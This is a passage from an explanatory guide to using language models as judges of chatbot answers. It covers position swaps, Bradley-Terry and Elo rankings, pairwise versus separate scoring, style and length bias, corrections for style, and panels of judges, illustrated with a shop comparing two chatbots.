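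Warnings like these don't reliably prevent position bias, so teams commonly use a position swap, in which they run each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes using this method with GPT-5.1 as the judge. GPT-5.1 had also written both answers in every pair, so a preference for its own writing could not favour either one.

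Suppose the shop has the judge compare its two answers about the headphones twice, swapping which is A and which is B. If the long answer wins both times, it is the winner. If A wins both times, the judge has picked a different answer each time, and there is no winner. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends calling such a pair a tie or sending it to a person. The shop should keep these ties separate from pairs that the judge calls equal in both orders, because a judge that contradicts itself has not given a stable verdict.

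Some teams also record how much better one answer is. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models by the hypotheses they proposed from incomplete evidence, such as the records of an accident. Their judge chose among five verdicts, ranging from "significantly better" for the first model to "significantly better" for the second. The first model received 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 points accordingly, and the researchers averaged its points across the two orders in which the answers were shown.

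Comparing answers takes more calls than scoring them when there are more than two chatbots. With two, comparing the answers in both orders takes two calls per request, the same as scoring each answer once. With five, there are ten pairs, so comparing them all in both orders takes 20 calls per request, while scoring takes five. Comparison also needs a second answer, which live traffic doesn't usually provide.

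The verdict is also only relative. If both chatbots promise refunds for 30 days, one of them can still win even if that promise is wrong. If one promises 30 days and the other 14, comparing them reveals a conflict that neither answer would show alone, but the judge still needs the refund policy to tell which answer is right.

### From wins to a ranking

Suppose the shop runs 200 requests through both chatbots. The new one wins 96 comparisons, the old one wins 40, and 64 are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the new chatbot's win rate is (96 + 32) / 200, or 64%.

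With more than two chatbots, the shop needs a way to combine the results of many pairings. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength z and assumes that the strengths determine how often one beats another. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, used it to place political texts on a scale, and write it as

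P(i beats j) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_i) + e^(z_j))

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit the recorded wins. Only the differences between strengths matter, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change any of the probabilities.

Many leaderboards convert these differences to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If one competitor beats another with probability p, the gap between them is

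Elo difference = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

A 64% win rate for the new chatbot over the old one gives a rating gap of 400 × log10(0.64 / 0.36), or about 100 points. If a third chatbot is rated 100 points above the new one, the model predicts that the third will beat the old one 76% of the time, even if the shop never compares those two.

With 200 requests, the 64% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the rating gap could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 140 points. The gap also depends on how ties are counted. If the shop drops the 64 ties, the new chatbot has won 96 of 136 comparisons, or 71%, and the gap grows to about 150 points. Zhong and colleagues use an extension of Bradley-Terry that estimates the frequency of ties separately.

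The model also assumes that all competitors can be ranked on a single line from weakest to strongest. But judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tripathi and colleagues found such cycles in 10.8% of samples with a small Llama 3 judge and 7.6% with a large one. Bradley-Terry will still produce a ranking from these verdicts, but the ranking can't agree with all of them.

A more serious problem for the shop is that the model doesn't account for why an answer won, so if the judge prefers polished prose, the strengths will partly reflect polish.

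### Differences that scores hide

Judges tend to use only a few of the available scores. Licht and colleagues asked several models to rate texts from 1 to 9 and found that the ratings bunched on particular numbers. When rating campaign advertisements for negativity, Llama 3.3 70B gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. On a scale from 0 to 100, models often give multiples of five or ten.

Zhong and colleagues found similar bunching in the scores from a 2026 judge. On their five-point scale, 95% to 98% of the scores in scientific fields were 4 or higher. In each field, the models' average scores fell within one point of each other, whereas comparison spread the models over 345 to 490 rating points. The two scales have different units, so the wider spread alone doesn't show that comparison is more accurate. Better evidence comes from experts, who made 1,500 comparisons independently of the judge.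 Their ranking of the models closely matched the judge's, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order, but in biomedicine the correlation was only 0.53. A ranking averages over many verdicts, so the judge could match the experts' order and still disagree with them about many individual pairs.

The clearest case for comparing answers side by side comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026). GPT-5 graded 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both by scoring each answer separately from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. Landesberg checked both methods against reference scores supplied with the answers.

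| | Scoring separately | Comparing directly |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the judge tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when the judge picked a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with each tie counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |

Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the scale's 101 possible scores. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score, but their reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. It must therefore have been able to tell many of these answers apart, even though it had scored them equally.

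These figures slightly overstate how well both methods work, because 500 of the pairs compare an ordinary answer with a deliberately unhelpful one. Landesberg describes the reference scores as proxies for true quality, so the scores may themselves be biased toward polished answers.

Another way to break ties is to score each answer separately and average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. A judge that returns a 4 may have assigned a probability of 60% to 4 and 40% to 5, and the average, 4.4, keeps information that the single score loses. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this on RewardBench pairs. Averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% when it scored answers separately, and comparing them directly reached 90.5%. Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate when scoring answers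 separately (79.3%) than when comparing them (at most 76.8%). Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of a second answer.

Licht and colleagues also found that averaged scores beat comparisons, which beat plain scores. Where a provider doesn't release the probabilities, a team can score each answer several times and average the results. When Landesberg did this with five scores per answer, the share of requests with a tie for the top score fell from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many of the newly broken ties must have been decided in favor of a worse answer.

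### A high correlation can hide poor choices

Some products generate several answers to a request and send the customer the one the judge scores highest. Teams often validate the judge for this job by checking how well its scores correlate with reference scores over a large set of answers. Landesberg shows why this check can mislead.

Suppose the shop's chatbot writes four answers to each question. Questions about opening hours are easy and get four good answers, while questions about customs charges are hard and get four poor ones. A judge that gives every answer about opening hours a 5 and every answer about customs a 2 will correlate well with the reference, but it can't pick the best of the four answers to either question because it scores them all the same.

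Each score can be split into two parts:

score = average score for that request + this answer's difference from the average

The overall correlation mixes differences between requests with differences between answers to the same request, but choosing between answers to one request depends only on the second kind. In Landesberg's main test of 5,000 requests with four answers each, differences between requests accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within requests.

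To measure the practical effect, Landesberg uses a quantity called recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best picks − quality of random picks)

A recovery of 0% means doing no better than picking at random, and 100% means always finding the best answer. Picking by GPT-5's scores recovered 21.0% and found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

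The test set can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge was no better at choosing between the original answers. A team should test its judge on answers as similar to each other as those it will choose between.

Direct comparison raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on the 7,000 pairs. The gains were less consistent with four answers. An exploratory analysis that combined the available comparisons found 51.3% recovery, compared with 20.7% for scoring. But comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter test, where the judge compared all six possible pairs for each request. GPT-5 recovered 68.6% by comparing and 79.8% by scoring, while GPT-4.1 mini recovered 12.3% by comparing and 26.2% by scoring. Comparison also used at least twice as many tokens as scoring.

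The stricter test was small, with 40 requests for GPT-5 and 100 for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% in that test but only 21.0% in the main one. That difference is too large to be chance, so the tests must have differed in something besides size. Together, they don't establish which method is better for choosing among four answers.

A shop choosing between chatbots, rather than between single answers, can average over hundreds of requests, so the judge's random errors largely cancel out. But a steady preference for polish still skews the comparison if one chatbot is consistently more polished.

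### When polish decides the comparison

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested side-by-side comparison on 319 pairs of answers in which the worse answer looks better. The pairs come from LLMBar, a test set in which people have marked which answer follows the user's instruction. In one pair, the user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The other surveys self-driving cars, voice assistants, medicine and finance. The survey looks more impressive, but it is the worse answer because the user asked for one example.

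The researchers had each judge score the answers separately and also compare them directly. They repeated this on 1,131 ordinary human verdicts from MT-Bench.

| Judge | MT-Bench, scored separately | MT-Bench, compared | LLMBar, scored separately | LLMBar, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
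| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparing answers side by side made every judge agree with people more often on MT-Bench but less often on LLMBar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 36.1% on LLMBar is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the attractive wrong answers were misleading it. Comparing lowered agreement on LLMBar by 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2 for GPT-4o, or six of the 319 pairs.

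Jeong and colleagues then read the judge's explanations for 100 of its wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway. The accuracy figures they report for this judge match GPT-3.5 Turbo's, so newer judges may do this less. A written explanation also doesn't prove what caused a verdict. Still, in these 64 errors the judge had the information it needed and gave it too little weight, whereas in the refund error it lacked the policy.

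Tripathi and colleagues tested style more directly. They started with pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to leave the facts and figures unchanged, including any mistakes. The judge then graded the pair again.

| Style added to the losing answer | Verdicts that flipped when the judge compared | Verdicts that flipped when it scored separately |
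|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy and complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

A flipped verdict isn't necessarily wrong. The judge may have picked the wrong answer originally, and a politer answer may be better for some requests. Close verdicts might also flip after any rewording, so some of the 35% may have little to do with assertiveness or flattery.

A second experiment does measure accuracy. Tripathi and colleagues wrote requests with three formatting rules each, such as a required number of paragraphs, and used a program to check whether answers obeyed them. They then made the rule-breaking answers more assertive. Judges became much less accurate when they compared two answers side by side, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two rules. Their accuracy barely changed when they scored the answers separately.

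For the same requests, when both answers obeyed all the rules and differed only in style, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. In direct comparisons, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties and instructed them to consider only the formatting rules.

The judges in both studies are old. Jeong and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, mostly from OpenAI. Tripathi and colleagues used four open-weight models from 2024, a small and a large one from each of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Landesberg tested newer judges, as did Zhong and colleagues, but neither study added style to the worse answer and then graded it both alone and side by side with the better one, so their results don't show whether comparison still increases style bias in 2026 models. The small gap for GPT-4o is a reason to expect a weaker effect in stronger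 judges, though it is only one model on one test set.

A team can repeat the experiment on its own judge. The team needs a few dozen pairs of answers, an assertive rewrite of each losing answer, and a neutral paraphrase of the same answer as a control. If the assertive versions flip many more verdicts than the paraphrases, style is affecting the judge.

### Do the findings conflict?

Landesberg's results favour comparison and Tripathi and colleagues' results count against it, but the studies measured different things. Landesberg measured how often a judge picks the better of two answers when one is better according to the reference, while Tripathi and colleagues measured how easily a change of style changes the verdict. A more sensitive method can both pick the better answer more often and be swayed more easily by style.

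Suppose a judge scores an answer by adding a small bonus for polish to the value of its content, then rounding to a whole number. When comparing two answers, it picks the one with the higher unrounded total. A plain answer's content is worth 4.3. A polished answer's content is worth 4.0, and a bonus of 0.2 brings its total to 4.2. Both totals round to 4, so scoring gives a tie, while comparison correctly picks the plain answer. If the bonus is 0.4 instead, the polished answer's total is 4.4. Scoring still gives a tie, but comparison now picks the wrong answer, because it skips the rounding that hid both the difference in content and the bias.

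Rounding can't be the whole explanation, however. On LLMBar, for the judges in the table above, Jeong and colleagues averaged the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, so a 4.3 and a 4.4 stayed distinct. If comparison only removed rounding, the two methods should have favoured the attractive wrong answer about equally often. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 52% of the time when scoring and 36% when comparing. Weaker judges, at least, seem to give surface features more weight when they see the answers together.

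The two benchmarks also use different labels. MT-Bench's labels are people's preferences, so comparison may agree with them better partly because it favors confident prose, as readers do. LLMBar's labels depend on whether an answer did what the user asked, which leaves less room for taste. Better agreement on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that comparison reduces fluency bias, and the LLMBar results are more direct evidence that comparison can make the bias worse.

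Whether the shop should compare answers side by side depends on how the two sets of answers differ. If two versions of a prompt produce answers in the same style, comparison can find real improvements that scores would miss. But the shop's old chatbot is terse and its new one is polished, so nearly every pair will differ in style in the same direction, and that is when comparison is least trustworthy.

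### Assessing each answer alone before comparing

Jeong and colleagues propose a hybrid called PREPAIR, which tries to keep the sensitivity of comparison without the extra style bias. It has three steps:

1. The judge sees the request and answer A alone, and writes an assessment.
2. It does the same for answer B, without seeing A or the first assessment.
3. It sees the request, both answers and both assessments, and picks the better answer.

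In the example about artificial intelligence, the ordinary judge chose the survey, praising its breadth. When the same judge assessed the survey alone, it noted that the user had asked for a single example, then chose the vacuum cleaner answer.

On LLMBar, PREPAIR raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 gained three percentage points, and GPT-4o went from 85.9% to 86.2%, a difference of one pair. For most of these judges, PREPAIR only brought side-by-side comparison back up to about the accuracy of scoring each answer separately.

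Jeong and colleagues also tested whether judges improve because they see the answers separately or because they write more. They asked judges to write an individual assessment of each answer with both answers in view. GPT-3.5 Turbo then reached only 37.6%, so nearly all of its gain came from seeing the answers separately. GPT-4o scored the same whether it saw the answers separately or together.

The hybrid can reduce agreement with people on ordinary pairs. On MT-Bench, agreement fell from 67.2% to 64.1% for GPT-4o mini and from 67.9% to 65.3% for GPT-4, while the other two judges barely changed. All four still agreed with people more often than when they scored each answer separately. The method also needs an extra call for each answer, but a team can store the assessments and reuse them when the same answer appears in another pair.

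PREPAIR gives the judge no new facts, so a judge without the refund policy could write favourable assessments of two wrong answers and then choose the better-written answer. The method is for judges that can detect a flaw but give it too little weight.

### What a position swap removes

A position swap removes wins that depend on an answer's place in the prompt. It doesn't remove a preference for style, because a judge that always prefers markdown will pick the markdown answer in both orders, which counts as a consistent win. In Soumik's experiments, the style bias was as high as 0.76, and swapping changed it by no more than 0.06 in either direction.

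Soumik also measured how swapping affected agreement with human labels, using 400 pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar:

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, swapped | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
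| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Swapping helped a little or made no real difference on MT-Bench. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the number of tests. On LLMBar, swapping lowered scores by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

Soumik concludes that teams should avoid swapping on adversarial or high-stakes material, but much of the loss in accuracy comes from how the test counts ties. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so a tie is always wrong. Suppose a judge contradicts itself on 20 of 100 pairs when the order is swapped. If the team had used only one order, about ten of those 20 verdicts would have been right by luck. Swapping turns all 20 into ties, so accuracy falls by ten points although the judge hasn't changed. Giving half credit for ties would remove this loss. MT-Bench includes pairs that people called ties, so extra ties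 can be correct there.

The lost verdicts matter if the shop must pick a winner automatically, because a tie doesn't give it one. If the shop sends ties to a support specialist instead, the swap is useful for identifying the 20 pairs on which the judge was unreliable.

Swapping had an effect even though Soumik found almost no position bias in these judges. Soumik measured position bias with identical answers, which are easy to call equal. When two answers differ but are similar in quality, a judge may pick the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. Many of its verdicts then depend on the order, even though it has no overall preference for either slot.

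*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied this using summaries of similar length. Four models each summarised the same 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four judges compared every pair of summaries of each article in both orders, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. Each judge compared 1,200 pairs in each layout.

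When the judges had to choose a winner, reversing the order of the summaries changed 24% to 53% of their verdicts. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second summary in both orders on only 1%. With the article last, those figures were 7% and 26%. A team that measures position bias with one prompt layout can't assume the result will hold for another.

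Adding an "Equal" option increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article first, GPT-5 mini's disagreement rose from 27% to 39%. It reversed its choice less often, but on many pairs it picked a winner in one order and answered "Equal" in the other. In the same layout, DeepSeek V3.1 answered "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its disagreement rose from 53% to 70%. The option can evidently change a judge's choices even when the judge doesn't select it.

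The option worked better with reflection. In this version, the judge rated the summaries on four criteria and wrote an analysis for each before comparing them. Compared with judging the same criteria without either remedy, the combination cut disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight settings. The 53% figure comes from asking for a single overall preference, so these reductions don't apply to it.

With both remedies, the judges contradicted themselves most on informativeness (a median disagreement of 43%) and least on fluency (4%). Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they have to pick a summary but can't decide which one has the more important content.

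The experiment included no human labels, so it measures consistency, not accuracy. A judge that always answered "Equal" would have a disagreement rate of zero but be useless for choosing a summary. With both remedies, the judges answered "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of consistent winners alongside the disagreement rate.

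## Controlling for style, separating criteria and using several judges

To remove a preference for style, which a position swap leaves in place, teams can make the answers look alike, correct the verdicts for style afterwards, change the judge's prompt, or use several judges. None of these remedies gives the judge new facts, so a judge that hasn't been given the shop's refund policy still can't check answers against it.

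### Making answers look alike before grading

The most direct remedy is to remove differences in style before the judge reads the answers. For length, this means holding every system to the same word limit. Zarei and colleagues had judges compare first drafts of news summaries, and the longer draft won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner.

Models often miss a requested length. The target was 10% of the article's length, give or take a tenth. GPT-OSS-120b's first drafts met it 60% of the time and GLM-4.5-Air's only 7%. The researchers had a program count the words, tell the model how far off it was, and ask for a revision, up to 100 times. Only 4 of the 800 summaries never met the target, and those came within 17% of it. After these revisions, the longer summary won about 57% of the decided comparisons.

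The drop from 74% to 57% isn't all bias, because shortening a draft removes facts along with words. Without human ratings, we can't tell how much of the original preference was deserved.

A word limit works best as a rule for the product. If the shop limits its chatbot's answers to 80 words, the judge grades what customers read. Shortening answers only for grading gives the judge text that no customer will see, and may remove the sentence that was wrong.

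A short script can strip headings, bullets and bold type without changing a word. Soumik recommends either this or an instruction to ignore formatting, but the nine strategies in the study include neither. The instruction may not work, since Tripathi and colleagues' judges rarely declared ties even when told to consider only a list of rules. Stripping also removes formatting that helps the reader, such as the list that makes the eight steps for resetting a router easier to follow. The shop could give the plain version to a judge that checks accuracy and the formatted version to one that checks ease of use.

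Tone is harder to equalise because a script can't remove it. Another model has to rewrite the answer, and the rewrite can change a date or drop a hedge that the customer needed.

### Correcting the verdicts afterwards

The alternative is to leave the answers alone and estimate how much style influenced the verdicts. The usual method adds a style term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(quality_A − quality_B + γ × style difference)

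Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The style difference might be the gap in length or in the number of headings, and γ is how strongly that gap affects the verdict. A computer fits γ and the qualities to the recorded comparisons, then calculates the win rate expected if the style difference were zero.

Suppose the shop's new chatbot wins 64% of comparisons with the old one, the style difference is 1 and γ is 0.35. A 64% win rate corresponds to a total of ln(0.64 / 0.36), or 0.575, inside the brackets. Subtracting the style term, 0.35 × 1, leaves 0.225, and σ(0.225) is 56%. Controlling for style therefore lowers the new chatbot's win rate from 64% to 56%.

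However, the shop can't get γ from those comparisons alone. If the new chatbot is always more polished by the same amount, the data show only that quality and style add up to 0.575. A γ of 0 would mean the new chatbot is better, and a γ of 0.575 would mean the two are equally good. Both values fit the data perfectly. The shop can tell which is right only if the style difference varies from pair to pair.

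Public leaderboards have enough variety because they compare many models. AlpacaEval, an automated leaderboard, has a GPT-4 judge compare each model's answers with a baseline model's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easy AlpacaEval's scores were to manipulate. Telling the baseline model to be concise or verbose shifted its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 22.9% to 64.3%. Correcting for length narrowed the range to 41.9%–51.6%. It also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

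Chatbot Arena then applied the same idea to its human votes. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added response length and counts of headings, lists and bold text to the leaderboard's Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In 2025 the leaderboard made the style-adjusted ranking its default.

AlpacaEval's 0.98 is a correlation with votes that Arena had not yet corrected for length, and those voters also favoured longer answers. It therefore doesn't prove that AlpacaEval's correction reduced bias, because the correction brought the judge closer to people's taste in length, which Arena later chose to remove.

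### Does the correction remove real quality?

The regression can't separate the effect of length on a judge's choices from the effect of the extra content that may come with it. Suppose the shop's judge has no bias, and longer answers win more often only because they are more complete. The fitted γ could still be 0.35, and the correction would then penalize the new chatbot for being more useful by lowering its win rate from 64% to 56%.

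The shop can avoid this by measuring γ separately, on pairs with the same content. It can write a plain version of each polished answer, check that the facts match and have the judge compare the two. Quality then cancels out, so P(polished wins) = σ(γ). If the polished version wins 59% of the time, γ is ln(0.59 / 0.41), or about 0.36. This also solves the earlier problem of estimating γ from comparisons that all differ in the same way.

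The estimate needs a lot of pairs. With 100 pairs, the 59% has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points. The corrected win rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 64%, so the shop wouldn't know which chatbot was better. With 1,000 pairs, the range narrows to about 52% to 58%, before allowing for the uncertainty in the 64% itself.

The formula also assumes that polish adds the same amount to every comparison. This matters most when the bias is large, so the correction is most trustworthy when it is small. Ignoring ties, Gemini 2.5 Pro's style bias of 0.76 corresponds to a γ of about 2, which would cut the shop's 64% win rate to about 20%. It seems unlikely that formatting matters that much when one answer is plainly wrong, so a γ estimated from pairs of equal quality may well overcorrect unequal ones.

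### Scoring accuracy separately from writing

A grader who likes one quality of an answer may also rate its other qualities higher, which psychologists call the halo effect. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing LLM judges addresses this by recommending a separate judge for each criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone.

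Separating the criteria also stops good writing from cancelling out a mistake. Suppose a judge with access to the refund policy gives the long, wrong answer 1 for accuracy, 5 for helpfulness and 5 for clarity, and the short, correct answer 5, 3 and 3. Both answers average 3.7. If the shop instead fails every answer with a low accuracy score and compares only the rest on writing, the short answer wins.

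*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) shows how much averaging scores across criteria can obscure whether an answer is correct. Three judges graded 573 answers to science questions with known solutions. The accuracy score had a correlation of 0.86 with whether the answer was right, compared with 0.55 for the average over the whole rubric and 0.20 for the relevance score. The researchers chose accuracy as the measure of correctness in advance, rather than picking the criterion with the highest correlation afterwards. However, the questions covered general science, which capable models mostly know, unlike facts such as a shop's refund deadline.

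Scoring accuracy as a separate criterion does not guarantee that judges will assess it independently of style. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers specifically to mark errors, and an assertive tone still seems to have misled them. A judge that scores only accuracy reads the same confident prose and may be misled too. The shop can check for this by grading polished and plain versions of the same answers. If the accuracy scores differ, style is still affecting them.

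Putting all the criteria into one prompt is cheaper, but it helped little in Soumik's tests. The judge scored both answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, then gave a verdict that didn't have to follow the scores. Agreement with people on MT-Bench changed by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points, with no statistically significant changes. On LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 58.5%.

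Longer instructions may change the kind of mistakes a judge makes more than the number. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models judge 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct solutions provided. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the level of detail in the prompt hardly affected this. But the share of their errors that came from passing wrong answers fell from 81% with a minimal prompt to 52% with a long prompt containing principles, steps and examples. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes 21 errors in 600 answers, so the long prompt would cut the wrong answers passed from about 17 to 11 and raise the right answers failed from about 4 to 10.

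For a shop that mainly worries about fluent wrong answers, this could be a good trade-off. But a team that lengthens its prompt should expect its pass rate to fall even if the chatbot hasn't changed. The labels are not fully independent of the judges, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the judges' consensus as the label wherever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed.

### Reasoning before the verdict

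Asking a judge to analyse the answers step by step before choosing gives it a chance to notice a flaw that a quick verdict would miss. Soumik tested this alone and in a combination that also included the rubric and a position swap. The table shows agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench pairs:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reasoning | Swap, rubric and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
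| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points but did not improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Some of the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama may come from calling more ties. People called 24% of these pairs ties, while these two judges called only 4% ties with the plain prompt and 16% to 20% with the combination. Claude's gain did not come from calling more ties, because its share of ties fell from 24% to 12%.

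On LLMBar, reasoning alone worked better than the combination. It raised Claude's score from 74.0% to 87.0% and three other judges' scores by 3 to 4 points. The combination lowered three judges' scores by 7 to 13 points, partly because swapping positions produces extra ties.

Soumik also measured the biases again under each prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4, the results were:

| Prompt | Agreement with people (MT-Bench) | Style bias (markdown over prose) | Length preference (longer over shorter) |
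|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.0% | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Reasoning | 65.2% | +0.49 | +0.06 |
| Swap, rubric and reasoning | 69.5% | +0.73 | +0.14 |

The prompt with the highest agreement has as much style bias as the plain prompt. A team that looked only at agreement would have chosen that prompt and reasonably but wrongly assumed that it reduced the bias.

Both results can hold because they come from different pairs. In most MT-Bench pairs the answers differ in content, so a judge that weighs content more carefully will agree with people more often. In the style pairs the content is the same, so weighing it more carefully gives the judge no reason to prefer either answer. People may also like markdown in some of the MT-Bench pairs, in which case the bias does not reduce agreement.

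It is less clear why the combination lost the improvement that reasoning brought. The rubric includes clarity, so a judge may give extra credit for tidy headings, but Soumik doesn't report enough to test this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern, with a style bias of 0.76 under the plain prompt, 0.60 with reasoning and 0.74 with the combination.

Reasoning also strengthened some judges' preference for length. GPT-4o had almost none with the plain prompt (−0.04), but scored +0.26 with reasoning and +0.28 with the combination. No strategy reduced this preference in every judge. A team that changes its judge's prompt therefore needs to measure each bias again, including those the judge didn't have before.

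Many current models already reason before answering, and it isn't clear that more reasoning helps them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low and medium reasoning effort in their ten models and found no meaningful difference in accuracy or leniency. However, these judges were given the correct solution and only had to compare the answer with it. Reasoning may matter more when a judge has to find the error itself.

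### Do different models make different mistakes?

A panel has several models grade the same answer, then averages their scores or takes a majority vote. The case for using a panel depends on the judges making independent errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. In the main test, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

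effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If φ is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes. Kohli measured 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges of the same ability. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Some items are hard for every judge, but that explains only part of this. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same kinds of items would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

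| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other texts (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two answers is better? (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem. On the main test, the average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike, lowering the panel's worth to 1.9 votes and its accuracy to 69.2%.

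Earlier work supports this. Kohli cites a 2025 study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, in which Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 language models and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. In *Judging judges*, a test by the software company DataRobot, a consensus of three or five judges was no more accurate than a single judge.

The comparison with the best single judge is slightly unfair to panels, because a team needs human labels to identify that judge. Without labels, using a panel reduces the risk of relying on a bad one. Apartsin and Aperstein compared four judges' scores with reference-based measures of quality on 900 answers. The individual judges' correlations with those measures ranged from −0.04 to 0.31, and the correlation for the panel's average score was 0.24.

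Panels also do well when their members err in opposite directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences from 1 to 7. Each model tended to rate consistently too high or too low, and averaging the ratings of three models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37%. The deviations were small even before averaging, at about a tenth of a point.

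### Why a shared bias survives a vote

Whether a panel reduces fluency bias therefore depends on whether its members lean the same way. Each judge's score can be written as

score = quality + bias shared by all judges + this judge's own bias + random error

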